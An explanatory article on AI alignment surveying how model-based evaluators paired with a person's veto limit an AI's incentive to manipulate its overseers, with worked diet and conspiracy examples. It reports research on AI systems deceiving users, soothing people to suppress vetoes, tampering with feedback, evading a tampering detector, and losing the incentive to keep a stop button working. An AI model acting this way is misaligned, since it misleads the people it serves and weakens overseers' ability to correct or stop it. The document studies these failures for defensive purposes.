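# Evaluating AI by a model of the person while keeping the person's later veto

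## Why a model of the person is paired with the person's own veto

AI alignment studies how to make AI systems act in line with what people want. Most of its working methods depend on human judgment. Someone rates what a system does, and training makes highly rated behaviour more likely. These methods stop working properly if the system can change the person who does the rating. Some designs therefore divide the judging between a model of the person and the actual person. The model scores the AI's plans, and the AI cannot change the model by influencing the person. The person keeps a veto, so they can block, stop or reverse what the model approved, but cannot approve what it rejected.

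*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) introduces the underlying problem with a woman named Alice. She has health problems, so she asks her AI assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. Some time later, she tells it to forget all that and help her order fast food. The assistant now has conflicting instructions and no obvious rule for choosing between them. It can defer to Alice's initial self, as she was before the AI had influenced her, or to her later self, who has lived with the assistant for a while.

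So far this is ordinary, since people change their minds about food without help from software. The second version of the story is more troubling. Suppose developers trained the assistant to maximise Alice's future satisfaction, and it learned during training that soothing her worries about her health makes her more satisfied than constantly encouraging her to eat well. It ignores her first request and supports her unhealthy habits, and Alice ends up genuinely satisfied. But the Alice who gave the original instruction might still find the outcome horrifying and call the assistant manipulative.

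### How an AI gains by shaping approval

In reinforcement learning, a system acts and receives a number called a reward, and an algorithm adjusts the system to collect more total reward. For chatbots, the reward is usually based on people's judgments. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare answers, a second model learns to predict which they prefer, and those predictions serve as the reward. Some developers add signals from ordinary users, such as a thumbs-up.

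A rating can rise because the service got better or because the rater changed, and the algorithm treats both the same way. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a personal assistant that regularly asks its user how satisfied they are. Even if no developer intends it, the assistant may learn to make the user easier to satisfy, for example by turning them into a generous rater or giving them simpler tastes.

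Some evidence suggests that training does find such strategies. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) trained language models on feedback from simulated users, and the models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive. When only 2% of the users were vulnerable to these tactics, the models learned to pick them out and behave appropriately with everyone else. Because the users were simulated, the results don't show how many real people would be fooled.

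A milder case involved real users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), an update on April 25, 2025 made its GPT-4o model validate users' doubts, fuel their anger and urge impulsive actions in order to please them. The company began rolling the update back three days later. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* attributes the behavior to too much focus on short-term feedback. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) defines sycophancy as a tendency to affirm the user's stance even against the facts or sound judgment. This mostly exploits opinions a person already has, which is less serious than giving them new ones, though fuelling someone's anger comes close to that.

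### A decision problem in which the judge can change

The standard mathematical model for reinforcement learning, the Markov decision process, has a set of states, a set of actions, a rule for how actions change the state, and one fixed reward function. Carroll and colleagues extend it to a Dynamic Reward MDP, or DR-MDP:

$$M = \langle \mathcal{S}, \Theta, \mathcal{A}, \mathcal{T}, R_\theta \rangle$$

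Here $s \in \mathcal{S}$ is a state of the outside world, $a \in \mathcal{A}$ is an action of the AI, and $\theta \in \Theta$ is a cognitive state of the person. The cognitive state includes preferences, beliefs, emotions and anything else that affects how the person evaluates what happens, because current techniques for learning rewards from people don't separate these cleanly. The transition function $\mathcal{T}(s_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1} \mid s_t, \theta_t, a_t)$ gives the probability of the next world state and the next cognitive state together, so an action can change the person as well as the world. Each $\theta$ has its own reward function $R_\theta(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$.

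The same event can therefore be good according to one $\theta$ and bad according to another. To score a whole course of events over $H$ steps, a designer has to choose whose reward function counts at each step. Three choices matter most here:

- Real-time reward, $\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R_{\theta_t}(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})$, scores each step by the cognitive state the person is in at that step.
- Initial reward, $\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R_{\theta_0}(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})$, scores every step by the state the person started in.
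- Final reward, $\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R_{\theta_H}(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})$, scores every step by the state the person ends up in.

Existing systems already make this choice, usually implicitly. Carroll and colleagues argue, under some simplifying assumptions, that a recommender trained on clicks comes closest to real-time reward, and that standard RLHF comes closest to final reward because the rater judges the answer after it is finished. Learning a reward model once, then optimising it for a long time, is closest to initial reward.

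Someone has to decide how to weigh the different versions of the person, even if we fold $\theta$ into the state as one more fact about the world. Folding it in restores a single reward function as a matter of notation, but writing that function in the most obvious way amounts to choosing real-time reward without saying so.

### Bob and the conspiracy theories

The three rules come apart in a small example. Bob starts in a natural cognitive state, in which he dislikes conspiracy theories. At each step an AI system can expose him to them or do nothing. Exposure turns him into a conspiracy theorist, or keeps him one, and doing nothing returns him to his natural state. Natural Bob scores exposure at −100 and being left alone at 10. Influenced Bob scores exposure at 100 and being left alone at −100. Over three steps the totals are:

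| Scoring rule | Expose Bob at every step | Leave Bob alone |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 | 10 + 10 + 10 = 30 |
| Initial reward | −100 − 100 − 100 = −300 | 10 + 10 + 10 = 30 |
| Final reward | 100 + 100 + 100 = 300 | 10 + 10 + 10 = 30 |

Under real-time reward, Bob's objection counts only at the first step, because exposure changes him and the changed Bob scores every later step. Over $H$ steps, constant exposure earns $100H - 200$ and leaving him alone earns $10H$. With two steps, exposure earns 0 and leaving him alone earns 20, so the AI does best to leave him alone. From three steps on, exposure earns more, and at ten steps it earns 800 against 100.

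Carroll and colleagues prove that this pattern holds more generally, for problems with two cognitive states and no way back from the second to the first. If the person's long-run average reward after the change exceeds the best average available without it, real-time scoring favours making the change, provided the horizon is long enough. A short horizon doesn't always remove the incentive to influence the person, because some influence raises reward immediately. Clickbait gets its click at the first step and loses the user's trust only later, so a longer horizon helps in that case. Final reward is worse still, because with a single step, converting Bob scores 100 and leaving him alone scores 10.

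A supporter of real-time reward could object that the example only works because of the numbers chosen. If becoming a conspiracy theorist is so terrible, natural Bob should have scored it at minus a million, and then the sum would give the right answer. Carroll and colleagues reply that this lets natural Bob set his score strategically, in response to what influenced Bob will report. Influenced Bob could do the same, and the scores would never settle. This suggests that adding up the scores of different selves requires some prior agreement on how to compare them, which Bob's reports alone can't supply, though it doesn't prove that real-time reward is the wrong rule.

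Initial reward looks much better in the table because it leaves Bob alone, but it does so only because he started in his natural state. If the AI first learns his preferences when he is already a conspiracy theorist, initial reward gives 100 for every exposure and −100 for every step without one, so the best policy is to keep showing him the material. If he then returns to his natural state by chance and wants no more of it, the best policy is still to convert him again, because his present wishes don't affect the score.

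This is lock-in, where the AI holds a person to earlier preferences after they have changed their mind, perhaps for good reasons. The same paper describes a therapy chatbot that learns a client's preferences while he endorses unhealthy patterns of thought, and then encourages patterns he would otherwise have come to question. Relearning the preferences every few months may not help, because a person whom the AI has kept in one state may ask at each review to stay there.

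### Foresight, hindsight and decoupled feedback

The choice of $\theta$ partly determines *when* someone judges. They can judge a predicted outcome before the AI acts (foresight evaluation) or judge an outcome after living through it (hindsight evaluation). Both approaches have defenders, who worry about different failures.

The weakness of foresight is that the AI can distort the prediction. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) studied this with a shopping chatbot. Only the chatbot could see a table of product features, so the simulated shopper had to rely on what it said. The shopper's utility was −1 for buying a product that failed their requirement, 0 for buying nothing, and, for a suitable purchase, the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid. When the researchers trained the chatbot on ratings given right after the conversation, satisfaction rose steadily while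 utility fell below zero. One trained model falsely told a customer who wanted an 8K television that two of the options had 8K resolution.

To fix this, the researchers simulated the purchase and its result, showed the result to the evaluator, and only then asked for a rating. Formally, foresight and hindsight ratings average the same utility over possible states of the world. In foresight, those states come from the shopper's belief after the chat, which the chatbot has shaped, while in hindsight they come from a separate world model that the researchers can keep independent of what the chatbot told the shopper. With simulated hindsight, utility rose over training and ended positive. A study with human participants also found gains in utility and satisfaction.

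That is good evidence against relying on first impressions, but it covers only part of the problem. The definitions hold the shopper's underlying preferences fixed, so the chatbot can corrupt only the shopper's beliefs about the product. Hindsight corrects a false belief because the television arrives and the shopper sees that it isn't 8K. Hindsight would not help Bob, who can look back on his conversion knowing exactly what happened and approve of every step.

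*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) relies on foresight instead. During training, an overseer rates how useful each action seems likely to be for the future, and the rating must not depend on what the action turns out to cause. The algorithm optimises one step at a time, so the agent gains nothing from an early move that corrupts a later evaluation. In one experiment, a coding agent wrote its own tests before writing the code. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught it to write tests that any code could pass easily, and the new method avoided this. The researchers acknowledge that the agent still has an incentive to make the overseer *think* an action will turn out well, which is the failure that Liang and colleagues measured.

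Decoupled feedback attacks both weaknesses from another direction. It is feedback on an action or outcome from someone whose judgment that action or outcome did not affect. In the version that Uesato and colleagues tested, the agent draws two actions independently from its current policy. It carries out one of them and asks the supervisor about the other, and it learns only from the answer to the question. Let $\delta(s,a)$ be the supervisor's honest approval of action $a$ in state $s$, and let $c$ be the amount by which tampering inflates the ratings in the state that follows. An ordinary agent that looks only one step ahead learns to maximise

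$$\delta(s,a) + \mathbb{E}[c \mid s,a],$$

so it tampers whenever the inflation is large enough. The decoupled agent learns to maximise $\delta(s,a)$ alone. Tampering still raises the rating of whichever action the agent happened to ask about, but that action is no more likely to be the tampering one than usual, so on average the inflation favours nothing.

The proof holds only if tampering adds the same amount to every rating, and Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that many realistic forms of tampering do not fit this condition. Bob's conversion doesn't fit it either, because it raises his score for exposure by 200 and lowers his score for being left alone by 110, which reverses his ranking of the two. Once the AI has converted him, Bob sincerely approves of exposure whenever the AI asks about it, whichever action it is carrying out at the time. To get decoupled feedback about Bob's conversion,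 the AI's designers need a judge whom the conversion has not affected.

### What the model protects and whom it overrules

A model-based evaluator is such a judge: a learned or simulated stand-in for the person that scores the AI's plans or outcomes and that the AI cannot influence through the living person. If developers build it from the initial self, it amounts to fixing $\theta$ at $\theta_0$. The AI can then talk to Bob for years without moving the function that scores its plans, so it gains nothing directly from changing what he approves of. (This assumes the model is accurate, and that the AI can't tamper with the model itself.)

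Removing the direct gain doesn't guarantee that the person stays the same. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. He isn't pursuing poetry, but his AI assistant could motivate him to. An AI that maximises his initial reward pushes him into it, because his initial self rates that life highly. Once he is living it, he hates it, and his current self scores each further step at −10. Derek's wants changed because of the life his earlier self ranked first, though the AI never set out to change them. The AI keeps encouraging him to write because the evaluator still scores writing highly.

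Derek's case also shows the most serious objection to this approach, that it undermines autonomy. He is an adult who has tried something and learned that he dislikes it, yet a model of him from before he tried it overrides his judgment. Alice may likewise have thought hard about her health and decided that an occasional burger is worth it. Telling her that a simulation of her past self chose differently is a weak answer. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) makes the related point that aligning an AI to any snapshot of someone's preferences can misrepresent their longer-term commitments.

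It would help if one could tell good changes of mind from bad ones by inspecting the problem, but the formal structure isn't enough. Carroll and colleagues describe another person, Diana, who is tired and scrolling on her couch while an AI personal trainer decides whether to nudge her to exercise. Tired Diana doesn't want the nudge. Energised Diana is glad of it and wants more, even for times when she is tired. The actions, transitions and rewards are exactly the same as Bob's, yet many people would let the trainer nudge Diana and forbid the recommender to convert Bob. Any rule that sees only the mathematics must treat the two alike. (And it isn't certain that nudging Diana is right; maybe she should be left in peace.)

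The cases presumably differ in how the change came about and whether the person would accept changing in that way. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, distinguish preference change in general from permissible change and from manipulation. They draw on the view that subliminal influence violates autonomy because, unlike learning, it leaves people with preferences whose origin they cannot understand.

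Asking what Alice would want with full information and plenty of time to reflect may not avoid the question. Franklin and colleagues point out that choosing these conditions already relies on meta-preferences, which are preferences about one's own preferences. Some people feel that they know what they truly want in emotional moments rather than through calm reflection.

Even close observation can fail to show whether an AI should trust a change in someone's moral choices. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) followed people's moral choices over repeated sessions and found groups who came to rely on fewer features of each case over time. They may have stopped weighing all the information, in which case an AI should probably discount the shift. Or they may have worked out what mattered to them, in which case their later choices deserve more weight than their early ones.

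If the later self has full authority, the AI has a reason to change the person into someone who approves, which is how Alice ends up content with her junk-food habit. But if the initial self has full authority, the AI may hold Alice to a view she has outgrown. Carroll and colleagues compared eight scoring rules, including one that allows the AI to act only in ways that every version of the person would prefer to inaction. Each rule either led to undesirable influence in at least one example or was so cautious that it often left inaction as the only policy.

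The evaluator, built from the person's initial self, decides what the AI may do. The later self can veto any of it but cannot authorise what the evaluator rejected. So the AI can't get permission to show Bob conspiracy theories by converting him, though it might still benefit if he then objects less often to its other plans. Derek can stop the poetry. Alice can make the assistant stop managing her meals, but she can't use her veto to make it order fast food if the evaluator has rejected that.

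## How the veto works and what incentive it leaves

Suppose Alice's assistant has to plan her meals for the coming month. With a model-based evaluator and a veto, the work goes in four steps:

1. The assistant drafts several plans, and the evaluator gives each one a score.
2. The assistant drops every plan that the evaluator rejects, for example every plan that scores below zero.
3. It takes the best of the plans that remain and either offers it to Alice or starts carrying it out.
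4. Alice can block the plan, stop it partway or reverse it. If she does, the assistant falls back on something else that the evaluator approves, which may just mean leaving her meals alone.

Most of the trouble comes from the third step, where "best" could mean the plan with the highest score, or the plan with the highest score after the assistant accounts for the chance of a veto. The two meanings give the assistant quite different incentives.

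The veto is one-sided because Alice can block plans that the evaluator approves but can't approve plans that it rejects. Let $E$ be the set of plans that the evaluator approves, and $N_t$ the set that Alice would let through at time $t$. The assistant may carry out only the plans in $E \cap N_t$. By influencing Alice, it can enlarge $N_t$ until it contains every plan, but it can't add anything to $E$. So even if the assistant wins Alice over completely, it gets only the freedom it would have had with the evaluator alone. If Alice could also approve what the evaluator rejected, the permitted set would be $N_t$, and the assistant would again gain from converting people like Bob.

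This protection is incomplete, because someone who can veto as often as they like can get the plan they want by vetoing all the others. Bob, once influenced, could reject news feeds until he gets the most conspiratorial one that the evaluator still approves. Designers therefore have to set the threshold so that every plan above it is acceptable, not just the top one. They also have to choose the fallback carefully, because stopping a plan abruptly can be harmful. Alice can drop a diet tomorrow, but someone halfway through a course of medication may need to come off it gradually.

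### Vetoes before, during and after the action

If Alice vetoes the plan before it starts, she loses almost nothing by refusing, and the assistant has had little chance to change her. But the assistant usually writes the description she is judging, and the shopping chatbot that Liang and colleagues trained shows how badly such descriptions can mislead. She also can't know yet what a strict diet feels like.

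By the second week she does know, so a veto then draws on real experience and saves the rest of the month. But the assistant has also spent two weeks talking to her, and some effects of the plan may already be permanent.

By the end of the month, Alice has the most experience to judge from, but the assistant has also had the most time to influence her. A veto at that point can change only what is still reversible. Alice can go back to her old meals, but she can't get the month back. The assistant can also discourage a late veto by making reversal expensive, for example by ordering three months of meal kits in advance. A design can give Alice all three chances to object, but a late veto can't replace an early one when the action is irreversible.

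### The score of a plan that Alice may veto

Let $M$ be the score that the model gives a plan if it goes ahead, $p$ the chance that Alice vetoes it, and $F$ the score if she does. The plan's expected score is

$$(1-p)M + pF.$$

In the simplest case, a veto leaves nothing of value, so $F = 0$. A strict diet has $M = 8$, but Alice is as likely as not to veto it, so $p = 0.5$ and the expected score is 4. A moderate diet has $M = 5$ and $p = 0.1$, which gives 4.5. An assistant that maximises the expected score picks the moderate diet. A designer would hope for this result, because the possible veto has steered the assistant towards a plan that Alice will probably accept.

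Now suppose the assistant can send Alice a soothing message every evening, which cuts the chance that she vetoes the strict diet from 0.5 to 0.1. The strict diet then scores $0.9 \times 8 = 7.2$ and wins easily. A lower $p$ has the same effect in this formula whether Alice likes the plan better or the messages have made her less likely to object.

The score doesn't depend on whether the messages are true. Hunger may really fade after a week, and Alice may be better off knowing that, but a false reassurance that worked equally well would raise the assistant's score just as much.

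In general, cutting the chance of a veto from $p$ to $p'$ gains the assistant

$$(p - p')(M - F),$$

which comes to $0.4 \times 8 = 3.2$ here. So the incentive depends on how much the assistant loses when Alice objects, and designers have some control over that. Suppose an early veto simply moves the assistant on to the moderate diet, so that $F = 4.5$. The strict diet then scores 6.25 without any soothing, and the assistant offers it first because a refusal costs little. Soothing still pays, but the gain falls to 1.4. A late veto can push in the other direction. If a failed diet leaves Alice worse off than no diet at all, with $F = -2$, the gain from soothing rises to 4.

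Even in the bad cases, the assistant can't get to a plan outside $E$ by soothing the person. Alice ends up on a strict diet that a model of her initial self approved, which is a much smaller harm than Bob's conversion. But she might well have refused the diet if the assistant hadn't influenced her, so her veto has lost most of its value to her.

### Compensating the AI for a veto

One remedy is to make sure the AI loses nothing when someone stops it. *Utility indifference* (Armstrong, 2010) describes a person with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the first sign of defection. An AI with its own goals has a reason to take control of the explosives, the detonator or the person. Making the AI indifferent to being destroyed would remove that reason without anyone having to understand its goals.

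Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) named the broader aim in *Corrigibility*. They call an AI system corrigible if it goes along with its creators' attempts to correct it, even though a rational agent would by default have reasons to resist. They looked for a utility function that would make an agent shut down safely when someone presses a button, without giving it an incentive to cause or prevent the press. They also wanted the agent to pass this behaviour on to any new systems it builds. They could not show that any proposal met all of these requirements. In the philosopher Elliott Thornley's summary of their problem, the agent must also pursue its goals competently the rest of the time, which rules out the easy answer of an agent that does nothing.

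*'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) shows the compensation most clearly. In its example, a robot at the door of a concert venue is supposed to give wristbands to people it judges to be adults. It loses a point if it asks for identification or if a human catches a mistake, but humans check only 1% of attendees. Later the same robot works at the bar, where it earns a point for each drink it serves to someone with a wristband and loses a point for serving someone without one. If it judged people honestly by their looks, its expected score would be about 0.50 points per attendee. Giving everyone a wristband raises that to 0.99, so the robot gives everyone a wristband.

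The fix is to pay the robot a one-off correction when its job changes. Let $R$ be the old reward function, $R'$ the new one and $h$ what has happened up to the change. The correction is

$$C = V^*(R, h) - V(R', \pi_A, h),$$

where $V^*(R,h)$ is the most the agent could still have expected to earn under the old reward, and $V(R', \pi_A, h)$ is what it expects to earn under the new one by following its own policy $\pi_A$. The correction takes away everything the robot stood to gain at the bar from its conduct at the door. Armstrong and O'Rourke prove that such an agent acts optimally for $R$ before the change and optimally for $R'$ after it.

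In Alice's case the change is the veto, and the correction is $M - F$. The expected score becomes

$$(1-p)M + p\,(F + M - F) = M.$$

The chance that Alice will veto a diet no longer affects its score. The strict diet scores 8 and the moderate diet 5, so the assistant gains nothing from soothing her.

But the assistant now offers Alice the strict diet, which she has an even chance of rejecting, because it no longer has any reason to prefer the plan she would accept. It also has no reason to keep the veto working. It gains nothing by repairing a broken stop button in her app, or by checking whether she meant yes or no when her answer was unclear. Since $F$ has also dropped out, it has no reason to keep plans easy to reverse. An indifferent agent will disable the veto for any small unrelated benefit, such as saving the time it takes to ask, even though it doesn't set out to do so.

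The compensation also has to be exact. If it is too large by $x$, the expected score is $M + px$, so the assistant scores higher when Alice vetoes more and has a reason to annoy her. Goldstein (2024), in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, discusses the same problem for agents whose goal is to be shut down, since they could manipulate people into shutting them down, but argues that it isn't so serious. If the compensation is too small, some of the incentive to soothe Alice remains. Armstrong and O'Rourke also note that their agent would neither gain nor lose by deleting the correction, so the arrangement isn't stable. They suggest shrinking the subtracted term very slightly to give the agent a reason to keep the correction.

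An explainer on the forum LessWrong, also titled *Utility indifference*, describes a related version in which the offset is the best score available without the button press minus the best score available after it. According to the explainer, an argument by Yudkowsky and Fallenstein has led people to believe this version is flawed. The suspected flaw is the minus sign, which makes the agent's total depend negatively on something it is also supposed to value.

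Partly compensating the assistant for a veto cannot keep the good half of the incentive while removing the gain from soothing, because both come from the same term. If a designer compensates a fraction $k$ of the loss, the expected score is $M - p(1-k)(M-F)$. With $F = 0$, the moderate diet beats the unsoothed strict diet only if $k$ is below one seventh. The gain from soothing is $3.2(1-k)$, which is still about 2.7 when $k$ is one seventh.

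Armstrong and O'Rourke have another method that does separate them. They make the robot's reward depend on whether a customer would have had a wristband if the robot had always checked identification, rather than on whether the customer actually has one. Always checking works well as a reference, even though it would be a terrible way to run the door. The robot can't change whether the customer would have had a wristband in that case, and it ends up giving wristbands and drinks only to people it believes are adults.

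For Alice, this means ranking plans by $(1-p_0)M + p_0F$, where $p_0$ is the chance that she would veto the plan if the assistant described it neutrally and then left her alone. Her actual veto still stops the plan.

| Plan | Ordinary veto | Full compensation | Neutral reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict diet | 4 | 8 | 4 |
| Moderate diet | 4.5 | 5 | 4.5 |
| Strict diet with soothing | 7.2 | 8 | 4 |

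The moderate diet scores highest in the last column, and soothing gains nothing. This approach seems the most promising of the three, but it depends on someone choosing the neutral description and on accurately predicting how Alice would respond to it. It also ignores honest messages that ought to change her mind. It controls only how plans are ranked, so if the assistant's training later rewards it for plans that actually go ahead, the real chance of a veto will affect its reward again.

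### An AI that values being stopped

The methods so far treat a veto as a loss and try to offset it. But Alice may veto the diet because it is bad for her, in which case an AI whose goal is her welfare should count the veto as a gain. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) builds a model around this idea. A robot is considering an action that is worth $U$ to a human, but it doesn't know $U$. It can act without consulting the human, which yields $U$. It can switch itself off, which yields 0. Or it can announce the action and wait for the human to either let it proceed or switch the robot off.

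Suppose the assistant thinks a strict diet is equally likely to be worth 8 or −6 to Alice. Acting at once is worth 1 on average. If Alice knows which it is and vetoes the diet when it is bad, waiting is worth $\tfrac12 \times 8 + \tfrac12 \times 0 = 4$, so the assistant gains 3 by leaving the decision to her. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that with a rational human, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks $U$ could be either positive or negative. This holds for the same reason that free information can't hurt a rational decision-maker.

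This assistant has no reason to soothe Alice. If its messages made her accept the diet regardless of its value to her, the assistant would learn nothing from her answer, so waiting would be worth only 1. It would lose 3 points by suppressing her objection, whereas the assistant in the earlier example gained 3.2.

The difference lies in how the AI interprets a veto. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also consider a robot that assumes the human will let the action proceed with a fixed probability, whatever the action is worth. For this robot, waiting is never better than the better of its other two options. This is the diet formula with $F = 0$, because the assistant there took $M$ as settled and Alice's veto as bad luck. More generally, a robot that is certain of $U$ will wait only for a human it expects to choose perfectly. An AI that assumes the evaluator's score settles what is good for Alice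 will therefore regard any veto she makes of an approved plan as a mistake.

Human error weakens the result. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, where it would be irresponsible for the car to offer the toddler an off switch. In the diet example, if Alice vetoed at random half the time, waiting would be worth 0.5 and the assistant would do better to act at once. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the analysis to any beliefs and any pattern of human error, and finds that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

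More recent papers differ somewhat on whether uncertainty is essential. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, model a human of limited rationality who sends signals to an AI that maximises the human's utility. They conclude that the AI must be uncertain about that utility to leave its off switch alone. *The Oversight Game* (2025) extends the original game to many steps, and at each step the AI chooses whether to act or ask. In this version, the AI defers because of the rewards it has learned from rather than any built-in uncertainty. The two results are compatible because the second allows designers to reward deference directly, though that probably brings back the question of what else those rewards encourage.

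The hybrid would clearly improve if the evaluator expressed its uncertainty by giving a range of possible values for a plan instead of a single number, and the AI treated Alice's veto as evidence about which value is right. That would handle the case where the model of Alice is wrong, but it doesn't settle what to do when the AI has changed her, because the game assumes that $U$ is a fixed fact that the human can see. If a month of messages has changed what Alice wants, $U$ could be her old preferences or her new ones, and her veto is evidence only about the new ones.

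### Vetoes that also train the AI

In the case described so far, Alice's veto ends the diet but doesn't change the evaluator or the assistant. Developers might also use her veto as training data, so that it changes what the AI does next time, and this can undo some of the protection.

If vetoes train the assistant, it learns to produce whatever Alice doesn't veto. It doesn't need to predict her reactions or calculate an expected score, because training strengthens the behaviour she left unopposed. If vetoes train the evaluator, they may stop being one-sided. A model that learns from comparisons will lower its score for salad when Alice rejects salad, and may raise its score for burgers as a result. Enough vetoes could then move burgers into $E$, which Alice was not supposed to be able to do.

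Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, set out two conditions for avoiding this when an agent learns its reward function and pursues it at the same time. The weaker condition is that the process is *unriggable*, which means that the agent can't change what it should expect to learn. Let $\pi$ be the agent's policy, $\xi$ its prior beliefs about the environment, $h_m$ what has happened so far, $h_n$ a complete history, and $e_\rho(h_n)$ the average reward function that the learning process $\rho$ arrives at after that history. The process is unriggable if

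$$\sum_{h_n} P(h_n \mid h_m, \pi, \xi)\, e_\rho(h_n)$$

is the same for every policy, from every starting point $h_m$.

The stronger condition is that the process is *uninfluenceable*, so that the right reward function depends only on facts about the environment and the agent merely finds out what they are. Formally, there must be some rule $\eta$ that assigns reward functions $R$ to environments $\mu$ such that

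$$P(R \mid h_n, \rho) = \sum_{\mu} P(R \mid \eta, \mu)\, P(\mu \mid h_n, \xi).$$

Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but the reverse doesn't always hold.

Their running example is a child who asks one parent whether to become a banker, which gives a reward of 10, or a doctor, which gives 1. The parent's answer determines which reward function the child adopts. If the child knows that both parents agree, asking just reveals their view, and the process is uninfluenceable. If each parent is equally likely to give either answer, independently of the other, the process is unriggable, because the odds are the same whichever parent the child asks. The child can still influence the result, because the parents may give different answers, and the choice of parent then decides the career. If the child knows that the mother will say banker and the father will say doctor, the process is riggable,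 because the child can get either answer by choosing which parent to ask.

Even an unriggable process can give an agent an incentive to manipulate its reward. Armstrong and colleagues describe an agent about to play chess. A coin flip decides which colour it plays, and it earns a point if that colour wins. Before the flip, it can invert the reward so that it earns the point if its opponent wins. Either way, there is a 50% chance that the reward will be for a white victory, so the process is unriggable. But losing on purpose is much easier than winning, so the agent inverts the reward.

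A riggable process can also lead an agent to choose an action that is worse under every reward function it is considering. Suppose asking the mother loses the child one point under both reward functions. A child who knows what each parent would say still asks her, because her answer leads to a score of $10 - 1 = 9$ and the father's leads to 1. In a simulated version where both parents would have said doctor, the agent learned not to ask at all. As long as the question was undecided, it could pursue money and credit itself with half the banker's reward. It expected a score of 4.9 this way, but it scored −0.1 by the correct reward function. An assistant that learns from Alice's vetoes could do the same by never showing her the plans she might reject.

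Armstrong and colleagues use an envelope to illustrate how to keep an agent from influencing its own goal. An agent that maximises the reward someone wrote in an envelope an hour ago can't influence what was written. If it must maximise whatever the envelope will contain an hour from now, it can write the note itself. If it must maximise what the envelope *would* have contained had nobody switched the agent on, it again can't influence the goal. An evaluator that developers fix at the start is like the first case, one that keeps learning from Alice's vetoes is like the second, and the neutral reference for ranking diets is like the third.

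Armstrong and colleagues warn that a process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable, so designers lose flexibility because they have to settle a great deal in advance. That is a good reason to let Alice's veto stop actions without automatically changing the evaluator. But the evaluator then keeps any errors it started with.

In decoupled approval, an agent carries out one action and learns only from feedback on another. The method is meant to let the agent learn without giving it an incentive to corrupt that feedback. Uesato and colleagues explain it by comparison with a slower procedure that amounts to a veto before the action. The agent describes what it proposes to do, a human scores the proposal, and only then does the agent act, or do nothing if the score is too low. No action can corrupt its own score, because the score comes first. Decoupled approval aims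 for the same effect without making the agent wait.

Let $k$ be the action that the agent asks about, which it picks independently of the one it carries out. If tampering adds an amount $c$ to the honest approval $\delta(s,k)$, the average update to the policy's parameters $\phi$ is proportional to

$$\mathbb{E}[\delta(s,k)\nabla_\phi \log \pi_\phi(k \mid s)] + \mathbb{E}[c]\;\mathbb{E}[\nabla_\phi \log \pi_\phi(k \mid s)].$$

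The last factor is zero because the probabilities of all the actions must still add up to one. This makes the second term zero, so on average the agent learns as if nobody had tampered.

Uesato and colleagues tested this in a simulated 3D room where an agent collected apples and its feedback depended on the positions of blocks that it could push. A standard agent tampered with the blocks in 78% of episodes and earned an average return of 1.0. An agent that learned from approval of its own actions, one step at a time, tampered in 18% and earned 13.4. Decoupling reduced tampering to 6%, with a return of 13.7. An agent that could not alter its feedback also disturbed the blocks in 6% of episodes, so apparently little deliberate tampering remained.

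The researchers also tried punishing tampering. They trained a detector that caught every case in a test on a separate agent, then penalised a new agent whenever the detector fired. The new agent learned to move two blocks a little at a time, and it tampered without triggering the cut-off in 46% of episodes. As with the soothing message, the agent learned to avoid the objection while continuing the behaviour.

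Decoupling would help Alice less than it helped here. A message that makes her accept the strict diet raises her approval of that diet in particular, and the proof covers only tampering that raises every score equally. Uesato and colleagues suspect that the method may still work if the agent rarely selects actions that inflate their own approval, but they have not proved this. Decoupling would also require Alice to judge plans that she never sees carried out.

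In the simulated-user experiments described earlier, Williams and Carroll (2024) tested something close to a training veto on language models. They trained a small Meta model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, in four settings: therapy-like conversations, booking a trip, advice about a risky choice, and political questions. Other language models played the users and rated the replies, and repeated rounds of training made highly rated replies more likely and poorly rated ones less likely. In some of the therapy conversations, the researchers gave the vulnerable users backgrounds that suggested they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot.

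Another model, GPT-4o-mini, then judged the conversations and could veto any of them before training. The researchers tried giving it a general instruction to spot harm, a longer set of written principles, and a five-point harm scale that excluded anything above 2. These three versions removed vetoed conversations from the training data, while a fourth used them as examples of what to avoid. The vetoes often reduced harmful behaviour, but no version was clearly best.

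In the booking setting, the booking tool always failed, and without a veto the model learned to tell users that their booking had succeeded. With the veto, it stopped lying and instead learned to talk people out of the trip, for example by raising doubts about the weather in New York. This discouragement is harder to notice than the lie, which most users would eventually have discovered. Discarding a conversation does not penalize the model, but it still affects what the model learns, because the only manipulation left in the data is what the judge missed.

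In the therapy and political settings, the judge could recognise much of the harmful behaviour, and in most settings it vetoed a large share of the conversations. The model still learned to give harmful replies consistently, although it trained only on borderline conversations that the judge had passed. This suggests that such a judge might do more good by blocking replies before they reach the user than by filtering the training data. Blocking would also have missed much of the harm for booking and risky advice, where the judge often failed to recognise the problem.

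## How reliable models of people and people's later approval are

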